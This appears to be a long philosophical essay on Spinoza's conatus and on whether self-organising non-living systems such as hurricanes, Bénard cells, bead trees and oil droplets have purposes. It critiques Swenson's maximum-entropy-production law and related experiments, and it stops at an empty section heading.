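Garrett and Edwin Curley find genuine purpose in Spinoza. In the Appendix, Spinoza mainly attacks the idea that God has purposes, and he also says there that people always act for an end, namely their own advantage. The striving for greater power is also hard to describe without mentioning what it leads to. If a person eats because eating tends to preserve him, that tendency helps explain why he eats, even if God never planned for him to eat. And since Spinoza refuses to treat people as an exception to nature, it would be strange if human striving were purposive and all other striving were entirely different.

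Spinoza's text clearly excludes a designer's purposes and leaves room for human ones, but it is less clear about whether stones have purposes. Agency depends on whether a thing acts as it does *because* this helps it last, or merely lasts as a result. The marble at the bottom of its bowl has a conatus on both the inertial and the purposive readings, but only the purposive reading allows that it may also have a purpose. On either reading everything has a conatus, so having one doesn't separate agents from other things.

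Spinoza distinguishes acting from undergoing. We act to the extent that an effect follows from our own nature, and undergo something to the extent that other things cause it. A swimming bacterium therefore acts more than one carried by the current. Because this distinction is a matter of degree and would apply to any system with a nature of its own, it is a more useful starting point for defining agency than conatus itself.

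### What it means for a hurricane to have a conatus

A writer who says that a flame or a hurricane has a conatus may mean literally that it strives to go on existing, as all things do. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for building self-organising, low-power intelligent systems, comes close to this view without using the word "conatus". It starts from the idea that anything that exists must behave in a way that allows it to exist, and attributes goals, stress and cognition to everything from fundamental particles to human beings.

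Anyone who makes the literal claim must attribute striving, though not consciousness, to stones and puddles as well as storms. They must also explain why things that seem to destroy themselves don't really do so, and give a reason to think that things have a power to strive. Spinoza's reason was that things express the power of God or Nature, and a writer who drops his metaphysics needs another one. *Ensoul* starts from the idea that whatever exists must be behaving in a way compatible with its existence, but this doesn't show that things strive to persist. A vase on a shelf meets that condition, yet the shelf keeps it from falling, and the vase does nothing for the sake of staying whole.

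The word "conatus" may instead express a structural analogy, in which the storm's activity helps it persist as an organism's activity does. Rising air draws in the moist air that feeds the storm, as an animal's movements bring it the food that keeps it moving. We can test this claim about self-maintenance. If we prevented a flame from heating its wax, for example, the supply of vapour would stop and the flame would go out. Nothing similar is true of a stone, so a stone has no conatus in this sense, and anyone who uses the word this way has given up Spinoza's claim that all things have one. The analogy does not imply that the storm has a goal. That claim needs a separate argument, though some researchers move to it directly from self-maintenance. CLEA, in *The Origins of Goal-directedness*, hold that self-maintaining chemical networks have survival as a goal from the moment they exist.

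Finally, the word may be a figure of speech. A forecaster who says that a hurricane is fighting for its life over land means only that it is weakening. The forecaster isn't claiming that the storm strives, so we can't infer from the phrase that it has goals or interests. A good test is to delete the word and see whether any prediction or explanation is lost. *Modeling intentionality in the human brain* mentions conatus as history, in an introductory survey of philosophers, between Heidegger and John Searle.

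Writers run into trouble when they argue for one of these claims but draw conclusions from another. We can interfere with a flame to show that it maintains itself, but that experiment doesn't support the claim that stones strive.

### Freya Mathews and Henri Atlan

In *The Ecological Self* (1991), the Australian philosopher Freya Mathews uses Spinoza literally, as a source for a theory of what exists. She combines his view that nature is one substance with systems theory and Einstein's physics, and asks whether we should pick out individuals as substances or as systems. According to *Minding (about) Matter*, her later book *For Love of Matter* describes the universe as a "cosmic self" that generates and realises itself, with smaller self-realising systems forming within it.

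Mathews wants to derive an ethics from this. She defends the interdependence of living things and a basic equality among living species. But if striving were enough to give a thing moral standing, and all things strive, then a stone would have the same standing as an animal. She therefore needs a narrower property to distinguish living things, and self-realisation in a system is a plausible candidate. Self-realisation is also close to self-maintenance, so her ethics would depend largely on a property that Spinoza didn't require of every thing.

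The French biophysicist Henri Atlan came to Spinoza from biology. He had argued since the 1970s that living things create order with the help of "noise", or random disturbance. Noise can dislodge a system from a mediocre arrangement and let it reach a better one. According to Rocha and Silva, people kept telling him that his work was a kind of unconscious Spinozism, and when he read Spinoza he agreed.

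In an interview quoted by Rocha and Silva, Atlan says that a stone and a cloud each have a conatus. He says the stone also has a mind, though only in Spinoza's sense that there is an idea of every body, and that the stone is not conscious of it. He rejects the translation "to persevere in its state" as too static. For him, conatus is the desire to remain in a dynamic condition that changes through encounters with other individuals. The character of this desire depends on how complex the body is.

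That is a good description of an organism but a strange one of a stone, which changes very little through its encounters until one breaks it. Atlan's appeal to complexity allows for the difference, but then complexity explains what organisms do, and the universal conatus adds little. He also equates self-organisation with being the cause of oneself, but in the *Ethics* only God or Nature is the cause of itself, and every finite thing depends on others for its existence. A cell that helps to produce its own parts is only one cause of its continued existence.

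Atlan uses networks to study how goals could arise without such assumptions about all things. *Self-organizing networks* (Atlan, 2000) starts from the familiar result that a network in a uniform or random state can evolve by itself into a stable state with a visible pattern. Most people wouldn't call that pattern a goal. *Emergence of Intentional Procedures in Self-Organizing Neural Networks* (2010) therefore examines whether a network can produce not only structures and functions that nobody explicitly programmed, but also goals that it sets up and achieves itself. In *The emergence of goals in a self-organizing network*, Louzoun and Atlan (2007) offer what they call a non-mentalist model of intentional actions, which explains them without mental states as causes.

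Atlan had earlier described consciousness as the memory of the past and unconscious self-organisation as what builds the future. A system can store the results of its self-organisation and later use those memories to produce something new. To an observer, a conscious decision then seems to have fixed the future in advance, though no such decision took place.

The idea improves on Heylighen's view that a goal is simply an attractor, because a remembered outcome could help to cause behaviour even when the system does not reach it. The system could then fail to achieve its goal. But a network of this kind, like a thermostat, could have a goal without maintaining itself. A positive result would show that goals can arise without mental states, but it would not show whether they arise from a striving to persist.

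Spinoza regarded mind and body as one thing under two aspects, so a complete physical explanation of an action doesn't show that no mind was present. A model without mental states therefore doesn't quite match his view. An engineer can leave out the mental description, but Spinoza would say that it still applies.

### Conatus as an inequality

Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, try to state the doctrine mathematically. They let P(x, t) stand for a system's viability, its capacity to persist when it is in state x at time t, and write conatus as

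E[dP/dt] ≥ 0,

where E is the expected value over a short period. The expected rate of change in viability must not be negative. They identify rising viability with what Spinoza calls joy and falling viability with sadness, and they insist that these correspondences are "not metaphors but structural mappings". Every system that exists, they say, must satisfy the inequality, and one that fails it passes into non-being.

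An unchanging stone satisfies the inequality because its viability is constant, so dP/dt = 0. Spinoza would not object, since he gave the stone a conatus too. But Yamaki and Churiki explain the inequality by saying that internal regulation makes up for expected losses, and the stone regulates nothing and has no losses to make up for. The inequality therefore can't distinguish a thing that keeps itself going from one that is merely durable.

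An ageing animal violates the inequality. Suppose we measure an old dog's viability by its life expectancy, and that this falls from three years to two and a half over the next year. The expected change is negative, yet the dog exists and may go on existing for some time. Choosing a shorter period makes the change smaller but not positive. Even a real stone fails the test, because it weathers. Since Yamaki and Churiki allow for sadness, they have to accept that things can exist while their viability falls. They could say that a system that fails the inequality is only on the way to non-being, but then existing systems need not all satisfy it.

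The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, their source for the idea of viability, uses a different condition, that a system is viable while its states remain within a certain region. In terms of P, that would be P ≥ P_min, where P_min is the lowest level at which the system survives. The old dog meets this condition until it dies, but the condition means little more than that a thing exists for as long as it does.

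The inequality also leaves out Spinoza's qualification "as far as it can by its own power". We can divide the change in viability into two parts,

dP/dt = a + e,

where a is the contribution of the system's own activity and e is everything else. If a rabbit's immune system adds two units a day while an infection removes five, its viability falls by three. On the inequality, the rabbit has lost its conatus. On Spinoza's view it is striving as hard as it can and a stronger external cause is overcoming it. His claim concerns a, and the inequality concerns the sum.

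Adding up viability across a group causes a similar problem. Yamaki and Churiki define a group's viability as the sum of its members' viabilities plus terms for how they affect one another. As an approach to aligning AI systems with human values, they propose that an artificial agent is virtuous if it helps keep this total from falling. But if two members start with ten units each, and one rises to nineteen while the other drops to two, the total increases from twenty to twenty-one, ignoring the effects between them. This meets the condition even though one member is close to destruction. Yamaki and Churiki reply that gains at the expense of the group eventually harm everyone, but in this example the group's total rises.

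They also claim that their principle is equivalent to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which organisms stay alive by keeping their sensations close to what they expect. In their formula for this, a system minimises the expected value of −P, which is the same as maximising the expected value of P. The formula therefore repeats their own principle with the sign reversed and doesn't connect it to Friston's.

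A better version would compare the system with what would have happened without its activity, and require that the activity make a positive difference:

a > 0.

The old dog meets this condition, because it would die much sooner if it stopped eating and breathing. The infected rabbit and a flame meet it too. The stone and the thermostat don't, because nothing they do helps to preserve them. But this is a condition for self-maintenance, which most things don't meet, while Spinoza claims that everything has a conatus. Yamaki and Churiki can't capture both ideas with a single inequality.

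## Autocatakinetic systems

A tornado and a bacterium both help produce the conditions that keep them going. Rod Swenson, a researcher at the University of Connecticut, calls both autocatakinetic systems. He claims that a law of physics explains why such systems form and why they seem to pursue ends. If he is right, purpose begins well before life does and requires neither Spinoza's metaphysics nor an observer.

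### The definition

Swenson (2023), in *A grand unified theory for the unification of physics*, defines an autocatakinetic system as one that maintains itself as an entity by breaking down energy differences in its surroundings, through the continuous coordinated motion of its components. It counts as one entity because each of its processes helps to bring about the others. The word combines *auto* (self), *cata* (down) and *kinetic* (concerning motion and the energy that goes with it). The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald used it long before Swenson revived it. Swenson prefers it to "dissipative structure", which he thinks people apply too loosely.

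In a tornado, the energy difference is between warm, moist air near the ground and colder air above it. A thunderstorm's updraft lifts the warm air and draws in more from all sides. As slowly turning air moves inward, it spins faster, like a skater who pulls in her arms. The spin keeps the pressure in the core low, which draws in more air along the ground. New air continually replaces the air in the funnel, but the pattern of inflow, spin and ascent persists.

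Researchers who set out in 2012 to build a formal model of autocatakinetic systems remarked that nobody had yet defined them formally. A simple pair of equations, offered here only as an illustration, shows what such a model has to express. Let G be the size of the energy difference and x the strength of the organised flow:

dG/dt = s − cG − bGx  and  dx/dt = x(eG − m).

The surroundings renew the difference, G, at the rate s. Some of it leaks away without any organised flow (cG), and the flow, x, breaks down more of it (bGx). The flow's relative growth rate is proportional to the difference (eG), and friction weakens the flow (m). With s = 10, c = 1, b = 1, e = 0.5 and m = 2, G would settle at 10 if there were no flow. But any slight flow grows as long as G is above 4, so the flow builds up until G falls to 4, and x settles at 1.5. If s drops to 3, G can't stay above 4, and the flow dies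 out.

These equations have a threshold and a circular relation, but they don't specify what is flowing, so an ecologist could use them for grass and rabbits. This generality fits Swenson's definition, which he applies to everything from cells to the whole planet.

Swenson does exclude machines and anything that runs only on rules, such as a thermostat or a chess program, which he regards as parts of larger autocatakinetic systems. An idling diesel engine is a harder case. Its flywheel compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, and the burning fuel turns the flywheel and drives the fuel pump. The engine thus keeps itself running by breaking down a chemical difference. Swenson could say that the engine is still there after it stalls, so its identity doesn't depend on a flow. But a dish of liquid is also still there after its convection stops, and he counts the convection as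 an entity. A better reply would be that people shaped the engine's cylinders, whereas the convection forms a pattern that the dish doesn't contain. The definition would then need a condition about where a system's constraints come from.

### Bénard cells

Swenson's main example is the rolling cells, named after the French physicist Henri Bénard, that form in a heated layer of liquid. Before they form, heat passes upward only through random collisions between molecules.

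Warm liquid is less dense than cool liquid, so if a small parcel of it drifts upward, buoyancy pushes it further. Friction slows the parcel, and it loses heat to the liquid around it. If the temperature difference between the bottom and the surface is large enough, buoyancy overcomes both effects and the parcel keeps rising. It warms the patch of surface above it, and the difference in temperature along the surface then pulls the warm liquid outward. There it cools, sinks to the bottom and warms up again.

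Physicists express the threshold with the Rayleigh number,

Ra = gαΔTd³/(νκ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, α measures how much the liquid expands when it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference, d is the depth, ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads by conduction. The textbook threshold for a liquid between two rigid plates at steady temperatures is about 1,708. For water 5 millimetres deep at around 20 °C, that means a difference of just under one degree. If the water is twice as deep, an eighth of that difference is enough. Swenson's liquid was open to the air, which lowers the threshold, and in very thin layers the pull along the surface matters more than buoyancy.

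If the plates are at 295 and 293 kelvin, conduction alone would carry about 240 watts through each square metre of the water and produce about 0.0056 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. If the cells carry 50% more heat, the rate of entropy production rises to about 0.0083. The ordered flow therefore produces entropy faster than disordered conduction alone.

Swenson thinks this experiment also refutes Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained the second law by saying that disordered arrangements of molecules are far more numerous than ordered ones. Boltzmann called it infinitely improbable that molecules would all move at the same speed in the same direction. Swenson's argument is that Bénard cells nevertheless form every time the heating passes the threshold. The argument is weak because Boltzmann was describing a gas left to itself in a box, while this liquid is being heated. The total entropy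 of the liquid and its surroundings still rises.

### A fourth law of thermodynamics?

The second law doesn't determine how fast entropy increases or by which route. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger and others pointed out that an organism can build order as long as it produces enough entropy elsewhere to compensate. Swenson replies that this shows only that the second law permits organisms to exist. To explain why ordered systems form, he proposes a law of maximum entropy production, which he also calls the fourth law of thermodynamics. It holds that a system takes whichever available path, or combination of paths, uses up the energy difference at the fastest rate the constraints allow. If ordered flow produces entropy faster than disordered flow, we should expect order to appear whenever it can.

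*Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* (Crecraft, 2023) gives another example that seems to support the principle. Methane and oxygen react very slowly when mixed, but a spark sets off rapid combustion, which doesn't revert to the slow reaction. However, the mixture can stand for years without taking the faster path. Swenson can reasonably say that combustion wasn't available until the spark arrived, but unless he has a way to tell which paths are available before seeing which one the system takes, the law fits every outcome.

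The Bénard cells also raise a problem if the plates are not both held at fixed temperatures, as they were in the example above, and an electric heater instead supplies a constant 240 watts per square metre from below while the top stays at 293 kelvin. With conduction alone, the temperature difference across the water settles at 2 degrees. If convection carries heat one and a half times as well, it settles at about 1.3 degrees. The same heat crosses a smaller temperature difference, so the entropy production in the water falls from about 0.0056 to 0.0037 joules per kelvin per second.

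Swenson treats minimising the energy difference and maximising the entropy as equivalent, but here the flow reduces both the difference and the rate of entropy production. He could include the heater in the system. Turning 240 watts of electricity into heat at 293 kelvin produces about 0.82 joules per kelvin per second, but this rate is the same with or without the cells, so the law would not explain why they form. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, describe the choice of boundary and scale as a key unsolved issue for the principle. They also report numerical work showing that some systems with several stable states favour the one with the highest entropy production, but note that other researchers have found counterexamples.

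The idea has a separate history in climate science. In the 1970s, according to Crecraft, Garth Paltridge came across entropy production as a quantity that atmospheric systems maximise. A simplified case shows what this means. Suppose that sunlight alone would keep the tropics 80 degrees warmer than the poles, and that each unit of heat F that the air carries poleward reduces the difference by one degree. The entropy production is then roughly proportional to

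F(80 − F).

Entropy production is zero when the air carries no heat, and also when it carries enough to make the temperatures equal. It is highest at a heat flow of F = 40, where half the temperature difference remains. A system that reduced the difference as fast as possible would carry more heat than that, so evidence for Paltridge's principle is not necessarily evidence for Swenson's law.

By 2009, Paltridge had come to see his own idea, maximum entropy production, as "not of any immediate practical value in itself" (quoted in Crecraft), though he credited it with prompting useful work in another field. The principle could still be true, but a law that applied to every flow in nature ought to help someone predict something that the ordinary equations for fluids and heat don't.

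Most of the wider discussion is sceptical. Ilya Prigogine, who introduced the term "dissipative structure", showed that close to equilibrium a steady state has the *lowest* rate of entropy production. Swenson replies that this result only reflects how flows near equilibrium weaken as the differences driving them shrink, and doesn't settle which paths a system takes. Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff concluded that farther from equilibrium, where several states are possible, no principle of this type could rank them. *Thermoeconomics*, a critical survey, counts Swenson's law among a "plethora" of supposed laws of evolution. Crecraft also wants a general principle, but proposes that systems maximise efficiency, the share of incoming usable energy they put to work instead of dissipating. That would favour an organism that uses its food for repairs over one that burns it as fast as possible.

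Swenson defends his law by saying that simple experiments could have falsified it and that none has in 35 years. The constant-power heater is such an experiment, but whether it contradicts the law depends on how he defines the boundary and the available paths. He also complains that other writers use "maximum entropy production" for vaguer claims that he doesn't make. A long, unreviewed preprint, *The Fourth Law of Thermodynamics (LMEP) and How It Makes the World* (2024), argues that a fundamental physics must explain why new levels of order keep appearing, which quantum mechanics doesn't do. That is a reason to want such a law, but it doesn't show that Swenson's is correct.

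### From heat flow to perception

Swenson thinks science went wrong when Descartes divided the world into passive matter and purposeful minds. He thinks the second law puts purpose back into physics, because energy differences tend to disappear on their own. He notes that Rudolf Clausius, who introduced the word "entropy", wrote in German that the universe "strives" to increase it. Swenson's argument depends largely on whether "strives" means more than "tends", a question that also arises with Spinoza's conatus.

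In 1991, Swenson and the psychologist Michael Turvey extended the argument to perception and action. They started from the law of maximum entropy production and the claim that order speeds up entropy production. They added that the Earth evolves as a single system. For example, living things put oxygen into the atmosphere, and only then could larger organisms evolve. Swenson looks to physics to explain such a change because there is only one Earth, so natural selection has no competing Earths to act on.

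The last part of the argument comes from the psychologist James Gibson. The light, sound and drifting chemicals that reach an animal carry very little energy compared with what its body stores. But their pattern depends lawfully on their source, so the animal can use them to guide its movements. A bacterium's motors run on the cell's own energy, and sugar molecules that bind to its receptors only affect how often it turns. It can therefore reach food that it isn't yet touching. Swenson and Turvey conclude that perception and action arose because they give access to energy differences that nothing could otherwise have used, and so allow the Earth as a whole to produce entropy faster.

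The conclusion explains what perception makes possible better than how it arose. Froese and colleagues object that a system can take only the paths open to it now, so the extra entropy that a perceiving organism will produce later can't be why its ancestors developed receptors. If the law drove the change, every step from a simple flow to a living cell would have had to produce entropy faster than the one before. Froese and colleagues find this implausible, because a cell has to store energy that it could have dissipated at once. They add that the genetic code is too complex to have arisen by chance and must itself be a product of selection.

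In partial reply, Swenson fairly argues that natural selection needs organisms that already grow and multiply, so it can't explain where the first of them came from. But this doesn't show that maximum entropy production explains the origin of life, which neither side has explained.

### Whose end is it?

A whirlpool over a bath drain makes the water run out faster, and when the water is gone the whirlpool disappears. *Teleodynamics* uses this example to argue that self-organising flows undermine themselves, whereas organisms do work to resist a further increase in entropy. The whirlpool is working against itself if its goal is to go on existing, but if its goal is to empty the bath, its disappearance is a sign of success.

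Swenson's account is ambiguous about whose end a vortex serves. He calls autocatakinetic systems "selfish" because they draw resources into their own upkeep, which suggests that the vortex serves its own end. But his law explains the vortex by its effect on the surrounding energy difference. On Froese and colleagues' reading, the system's goal is to maximise entropy production, and the vortex is only a means to it. The same ambiguity arises for the tree-like structures that metal beads form in electrified oil, because a structure that lasts also dissipates more.

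The conflict is easier to see in organisms. Ten kilograms of body fat hold about 370 megajoules. A resting person who gives off 100 watts would take about six weeks to use that much energy, while a fire could release it in about an hour. The slower rate benefits the person but produces entropy more slowly than the fire would. Swenson can reply that entropy production is maximized only "given the constraints", and that the body's chemistry limits how fast fat burns. But the body builds and maintains that chemistry itself. Froese and colleagues therefore ask how a flow structure could come to reduce its own rate of dissipation, as organisms do, if the general tendency is always to increase it.

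Another objection is that a goal must allow for failure. If maximum entropy production is a law of nature, no system can fail to follow it. A hurricane that weakens over land still follows the law, because it dissipates energy as fast as its new circumstances allow. If systems can fail to maximise entropy production, then maximising it could be a goal, but the law is false. Froese and colleagues reach a related result with their "participation criterion", which requires a goal to make a measurable difference to behaviour. Both versions of the objection leave Swenson's account of self-maintaining flows intact but remove the reason for calling the flow of heat purposeful.

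### The hurricane and the bacterium

The definition fits both a hurricane and a bacterium. Both break down energy differences, and in both a circular set of processes maintains the form while the matter changes. Swenson accepts this, but says that only some autocatakinetic systems are alive. Seen from outside, living things show what he calls intentionality, which is behaviour directed to an end and guided by meaningful information, whether or not there is a conscious plan.

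His evidence is that living things aren't bound by the energy differences around them. Bénard cells vanish when the heat source is removed, but a bacterium without food may become dormant until more arrives, or move about more and find some elsewhere. It also swims up chemical gradients, often against the direction local forces would take it.

Movement up a gradient isn't enough for agency. Crecraft mentions the thermocouple, a junction of two metals in which a flow of heat pushes electrons up a voltage gradient, though no one considers this goal-seeking. The bacterium differs because the sugar outside steers it while its own stored energy powers it. A hurricane, by contrast, draws its power from the same warm water that affects its strength.

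The second difference Swenson finds is that living things produce their own components with the help of sequences such as DNA. Copying a strand of a given length takes the same amount of energy whatever the order of its units, so the order can serve as a record. A hurricane has no such record, but even a sterile mule does, because its cells copy their DNA. The mule therefore counts as alive under Swenson's test.

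These differences are real, but Swenson has to add them to the definition. Steering is also separate from power in some nonliving systems. A thermostat, for example, responds to the temperature of the room and switches a heater that runs on electricity. The thermostat is ruled out because it doesn't maintain itself, and the hurricane because no separate signal guides it. The bacterium and the mule meet both conditions, so the two together are a more plausible test for agency than autocatakinesis alone.

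Gibson's concept of information doesn't explain how a bacterium could make a mistake. Some bacteria swim toward chemicals that resemble their food but that they can't digest. The pattern at their receptors depends on its source just as lawfully as it would with real food. The cell has made a mistake only in relation to what it needs, and having needs doesn't distinguish it from a hurricane, which needs warm water.

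## Experiments with non-living systems

Researchers can do experiments on small systems in a dish or a computer that they can't do on a hurricane, such as moving the system away from what sustains it to see whether it returns. Some of these non-living systems move toward what sustains them, and a few also repair damage. Such movement may help a system last even if it is no more regulated than a marble's roll to the bottom of a bowl. To find out whether a system regulates its behaviour, an experimenter has to test whether it would go somewhere else if its needs were different.

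### A tree of metal beads

Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, placed 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres wide, in a dish of viscous oil. They grounded a metal ring in the oil and applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts to an electrode about 4 centimetres above the surface. The beads moved out from the centre and lined up in strings. Once a string touched the ring, it became the trunk of a tree-shaped structure with swaying branches, and this tree crept along the ring rather like a worm. Repeated trials at about 26,000 volts produced trees of very different shapes that all carried almost the same current.

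The rate of entropy production is

Σ = VI/T,

where V is the voltage, I the current and T the temperature. With 26,000 volts, 50 microamps and 293 kelvin, it is about 0.0044 joules per kelvin per second. Since the voltage and temperature hardly changed, entropy production rose and fell with the current. To say that the tree moves toward higher entropy production is therefore to say that it moves to where it carries more current.

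To test this, Kondepudi and colleagues moved the electrode off-centre and used two plastic gates to confine a branchless tree to a stretch of the ring where it carried little current. The tree moved back and forth between the gates until the researchers opened one, then moved to a place where it carried more current. When they tilted the dish five degrees for five seconds to dislodge a tree from its preferred place, it returned. When they coated part of the ring with a poor conductor, a tree moved slowly up to the edge of the coating and then moved away.

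The trees also repair themselves. If someone cuts off a section with several branches, the beads reattach, sometimes in a different arrangement, and the current returns to its earlier level. In another experiment, Kondepudi and colleagues arranged 20 beads by hand into several small trees. The current was higher when the trees were fewer and longer, and highest with a single tree of 20 beads. When tilting the dish broke up the small trees, the beads tended to form longer ones.

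Kondepudi and colleagues call a system "end-directed" if it reaches the same kind of final state by many different paths. They compare this with a closed system that settles into its state of lowest free energy, where thermodynamics specifies the final state but not the path. This sense is weak, since it also covers the cooling cup of tea. "Energy-seeking" means that the tree moves to places where it receives more energy and avoids those where it receives less.

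Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon make a stronger claim in a later paper, *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (2020). They call the tree's movement foraging and say that its function is intrinsic, whereas a machine's function comes from its makers or users. The beads at the tips collect charge and the others pass it on, though nobody assigned them these roles. The comparison with foraging is reasonable because the current creates the forces that hold the tree together, and the tree falls apart when the voltage is off.

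But a second system in the same paper shows that higher entropy production doesn't always help a system last. Benzoquinone pellets float on water and slowly dissolve, which makes the surface tension around them uneven and propels them. Groups of pellets tend to move to water that contains less dissolved benzoquinone, where they dissolve faster and so produce entropy faster. Kondepudi and colleagues call this foraging too, but a pellet that dissolves faster also disappears sooner.

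### What moves the tree

The electrode sprays charge through the air onto the oil. Its field also separates the charges within each bead, making one side positive and the other negative. An uneven field pulls these beads toward where it is stronger. The opposite sides of neighbouring beads also attract each other, which draws the beads into strings. A string that touches the ring drains charge to the ground, and the charge remaining on the surrounding oil then attracts the string. The oil also flows, which makes a full calculation practically impossible.

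De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, explained one part of the motion. A tree that gates hold at its base will swing from side to side for as long as eight hours. They proposed that its tip drains the charge nearby and is then drawn to places where more charge remains. By the time it has drained those, charge has built up again where it started. In their model, the position x of the tip obeys

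d²x/dt² = −β dx/dt + μ dE/dx + qE,

where β measures the drag of the oil, E is the field from the charge on its surface, q is the tip's own charge and μ measures the separation of charge within it. The equation contains no term for entropy production or for whether the tree holds together.

The model predicts that charge will build up elsewhere if the tip stays still. De Bari and colleagues used a magnet to hold the tip near one end of its swing for about 100 seconds, then released it. The tip reached an average peak speed of 8.3 millimetres per second, compared with 6.8 in ordinary swings. This result supports the explanation, although there were only seven trials and in one of them the released tip was slower than usual.

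De Bari and colleagues also tested whether swinging increases the current. A tree that swung freely carried more current than one with its tip held magnetically near the electrode, where charge is most plentiful. On a scale where 1 is the highest value recorded, the averages were 0.51 and 0.35. These figures exclude the current that bypasses the tree, which makes the effect look larger than it is. In this version of the apparatus, a tree adds about 0.2 microamps to the roughly 10.5 that flow without it. If 0.2 microamps is taken as the top of the scale, swinging adds about 0.03 microamps, or 0.3% of the total. Maximum entropy production is a poor explanation of the swinging if the dish produces entropy almost as fast when the tree doesn't swing.

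Two trees can also affect each other. De Bari, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, paired two five-bead trees, one of which had a chromium tip that a magnet could hold away from the electrode. When the trees' bases were 2 centimetres apart, holding that tree made the other carry more current and swing more widely, with an average swing of 8.2 millimetres instead of 7.7. At 10 centimetres, holding it made no measurable difference. This control supports the view that the trees interact through the charge they share.

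When the magnet holds one tree away from the electrode, that tree drains less charge, which leaves more for the second tree. De Bari and colleagues call the second tree's response compensation and compare it to the way a speaker's upper lip moves further when a device stops the lower lip from rising. But two taps on a weak water supply behave similarly. Closing one makes more water come out of the other, though nobody thinks the second tap is making up for the first.

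An experimenter could test whether a tree regulates its behaviour by arranging the dish so that the strongest current would shake the tree apart, then seeing whether the tree avoids that current. The charge-depletion model implies that it would not, because only the field and the drag determine where the tip goes. In this model, the tree moves down a gradient that it continually reshapes by draining charge. The movement usually helps the tree persist because the current that attracts it also holds it together.

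### Droplets driven by surface tension

The surface of a liquid pulls inward like a stretched skin, and the strength of this pull is called surface tension. Surfactants, which are soap-like molecules, weaken it. If one side of an oil droplet in water has more surfactant than the other, the droplet's surface flows toward the side with less, where the tension is stronger. This movement, called Marangoni flow, drags the surrounding water backward and propels the droplet forward. In *Deformable Self-Propelled Micro-Object Comprising Underwater Oil Droplets*, the initial difference arises by chance when surfactant settles unevenly, and the movement continues as the droplet takes up more surfactant from the water.

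The biochemist Martin Hanczyc and his colleagues made a droplet that produces its own surfactant. They put nitrobenzene containing oleic anhydride into alkaline water, where the anhydride reacts at the droplet's surface. According to *Droplets* (Hanczyc, 2014), such a droplet moves for minutes or hours, until its fuel runs out or its waste slows the reaction. It moves away from the waste it leaves behind. If the water is more alkaline on one side, the droplet moves toward that side, where its reaction runs faster.

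Other droplets have no such reaction and move only along a gradient that someone has set up. Hanczyc compares these droplets, including those that solve mazes, to a ball rolling down a hill. *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010) reported that droplets giving off a surfactant found the shortest path to a source of acid at an exit. *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010) describes the setup: the channels were 1 millimetre wide and held an alkaline solution, with a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at one opening and the droplet at another.

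The acid largely determines the droplet's route through the maze. It spreads from the gel through the channels, and its concentration changes most steeply along the shortest route. The droplet follows the steepest gradient and stops when it reaches the lowest energy state available. Hanczyc contrasts this with a slime mould, which first grows along many paths and then reinforces the one that succeeds. Reaching the acid doesn't refuel the droplet, so solving the maze doesn't help it persist. If someone put the gel at a dead end, the droplet would presumably go there just as readily.

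Jitka Čejková, Hanczyc and others made droplets of decanol, an oily alcohol, that follow salt gradients. The droplets can reverse direction repeatedly, carry a chemical cargo through a maze and go toward the stronger of two gradients, which may make them useful for delivering substances. Going toward the stronger gradient doesn't by itself show agency, since a ball also rolls down the steeper of two slopes. The salt isn't fuel for the droplet, so here too the movement doesn't help the droplet maintain itself.

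A droplet that approaches a chemical may not be propelling itself. In *Positional Information‐Based Organization of Surfactant Droplet Swarms* (2024), researchers injected acid into a dish containing 50 droplets. As a control, they injected a salt solution instead. The dense salt solution set up currents in the water that slowly carried the droplets toward the injection point. Without this control, researchers could mistake such drifting for a response to the acid.

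In one system, movement supports the chemistry that causes it. *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion* (2021) describes a reaction that produces a lipid, or fatty molecule, from one ingredient in oil and another in water. The lipid speeds up its own production by bringing more of the two ingredients together. It also makes droplets of octanol move, and their motion speeds up lipid production further. The octanol doesn't take part in the reaction, so the movement sustains the production of lipid rather than the droplet.

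### Changing what a droplet needs

An oil droplet remains a droplet without any supply of energy. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, therefore takes the thing that persists to be the combination of the surface reaction, the Marangoni flow and the movement. These processes stop if their ingredients run out. He simulated a droplet 2 millimetres wide in a dish 20 millimetres wide, with the reaction

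P + H → 2A,

where P is a fuel, H stands for the alkalinity of the water and A is the surfactant.

In the first case Egbert simulated, the droplet had a fixed store of P. It moved to where H was more plentiful, and its reaction ended sooner than that of a droplet held in place, though both produced the same total amount of A. The movement therefore shortened the reaction that drove it. Hanczyc's real droplet also carries a limited supply of fuel, so it is closer to this case than to those Egbert simulated next.

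In those later simulations, the droplet could also take up P from the water. P was most concentrated 1.5 millimetres to the right of the centre and H 1.5 millimetres to the left, and Egbert kept both concentrations fixed. The droplet moved back and forth and came to rest between the two peaks. Near the P peak, a shortage of H limited the reaction, so the side facing the H peak reacted faster and the droplet turned back. It produced more A than a droplet that did not move. However, when Egbert let the droplet use up the chemicals around it, the water it had already depleted cut it off from the remaining P.

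Egbert then changed how quickly the simulated droplet could absorb P and left the water unchanged. The droplet settled nearer the P peak when absorption was slow, but went to the H peak when absorption was so fast that P was no longer scarce. A droplet that followed only one chemical would have stopped in the same place each time, so this result distinguishes a response to a system's own needs from a response to an outside gradient. Biologists use a similar test on bacteria, checking whether a mutant that can no longer digest a substance still swims toward it. Some do, which shows that their swimming doesn't depend on how well they can use the substance.

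However, the droplet responds to the speed of its reaction, not to how long the reaction will last. In the first simulation, it went where the reaction was faster even though this used up its fuel sooner. A second test is therefore to make a faster reaction harmful in the long run and see whether the system slows down, as a bacterium does by becoming dormant when food runs out.

### Spots that grow toward their food

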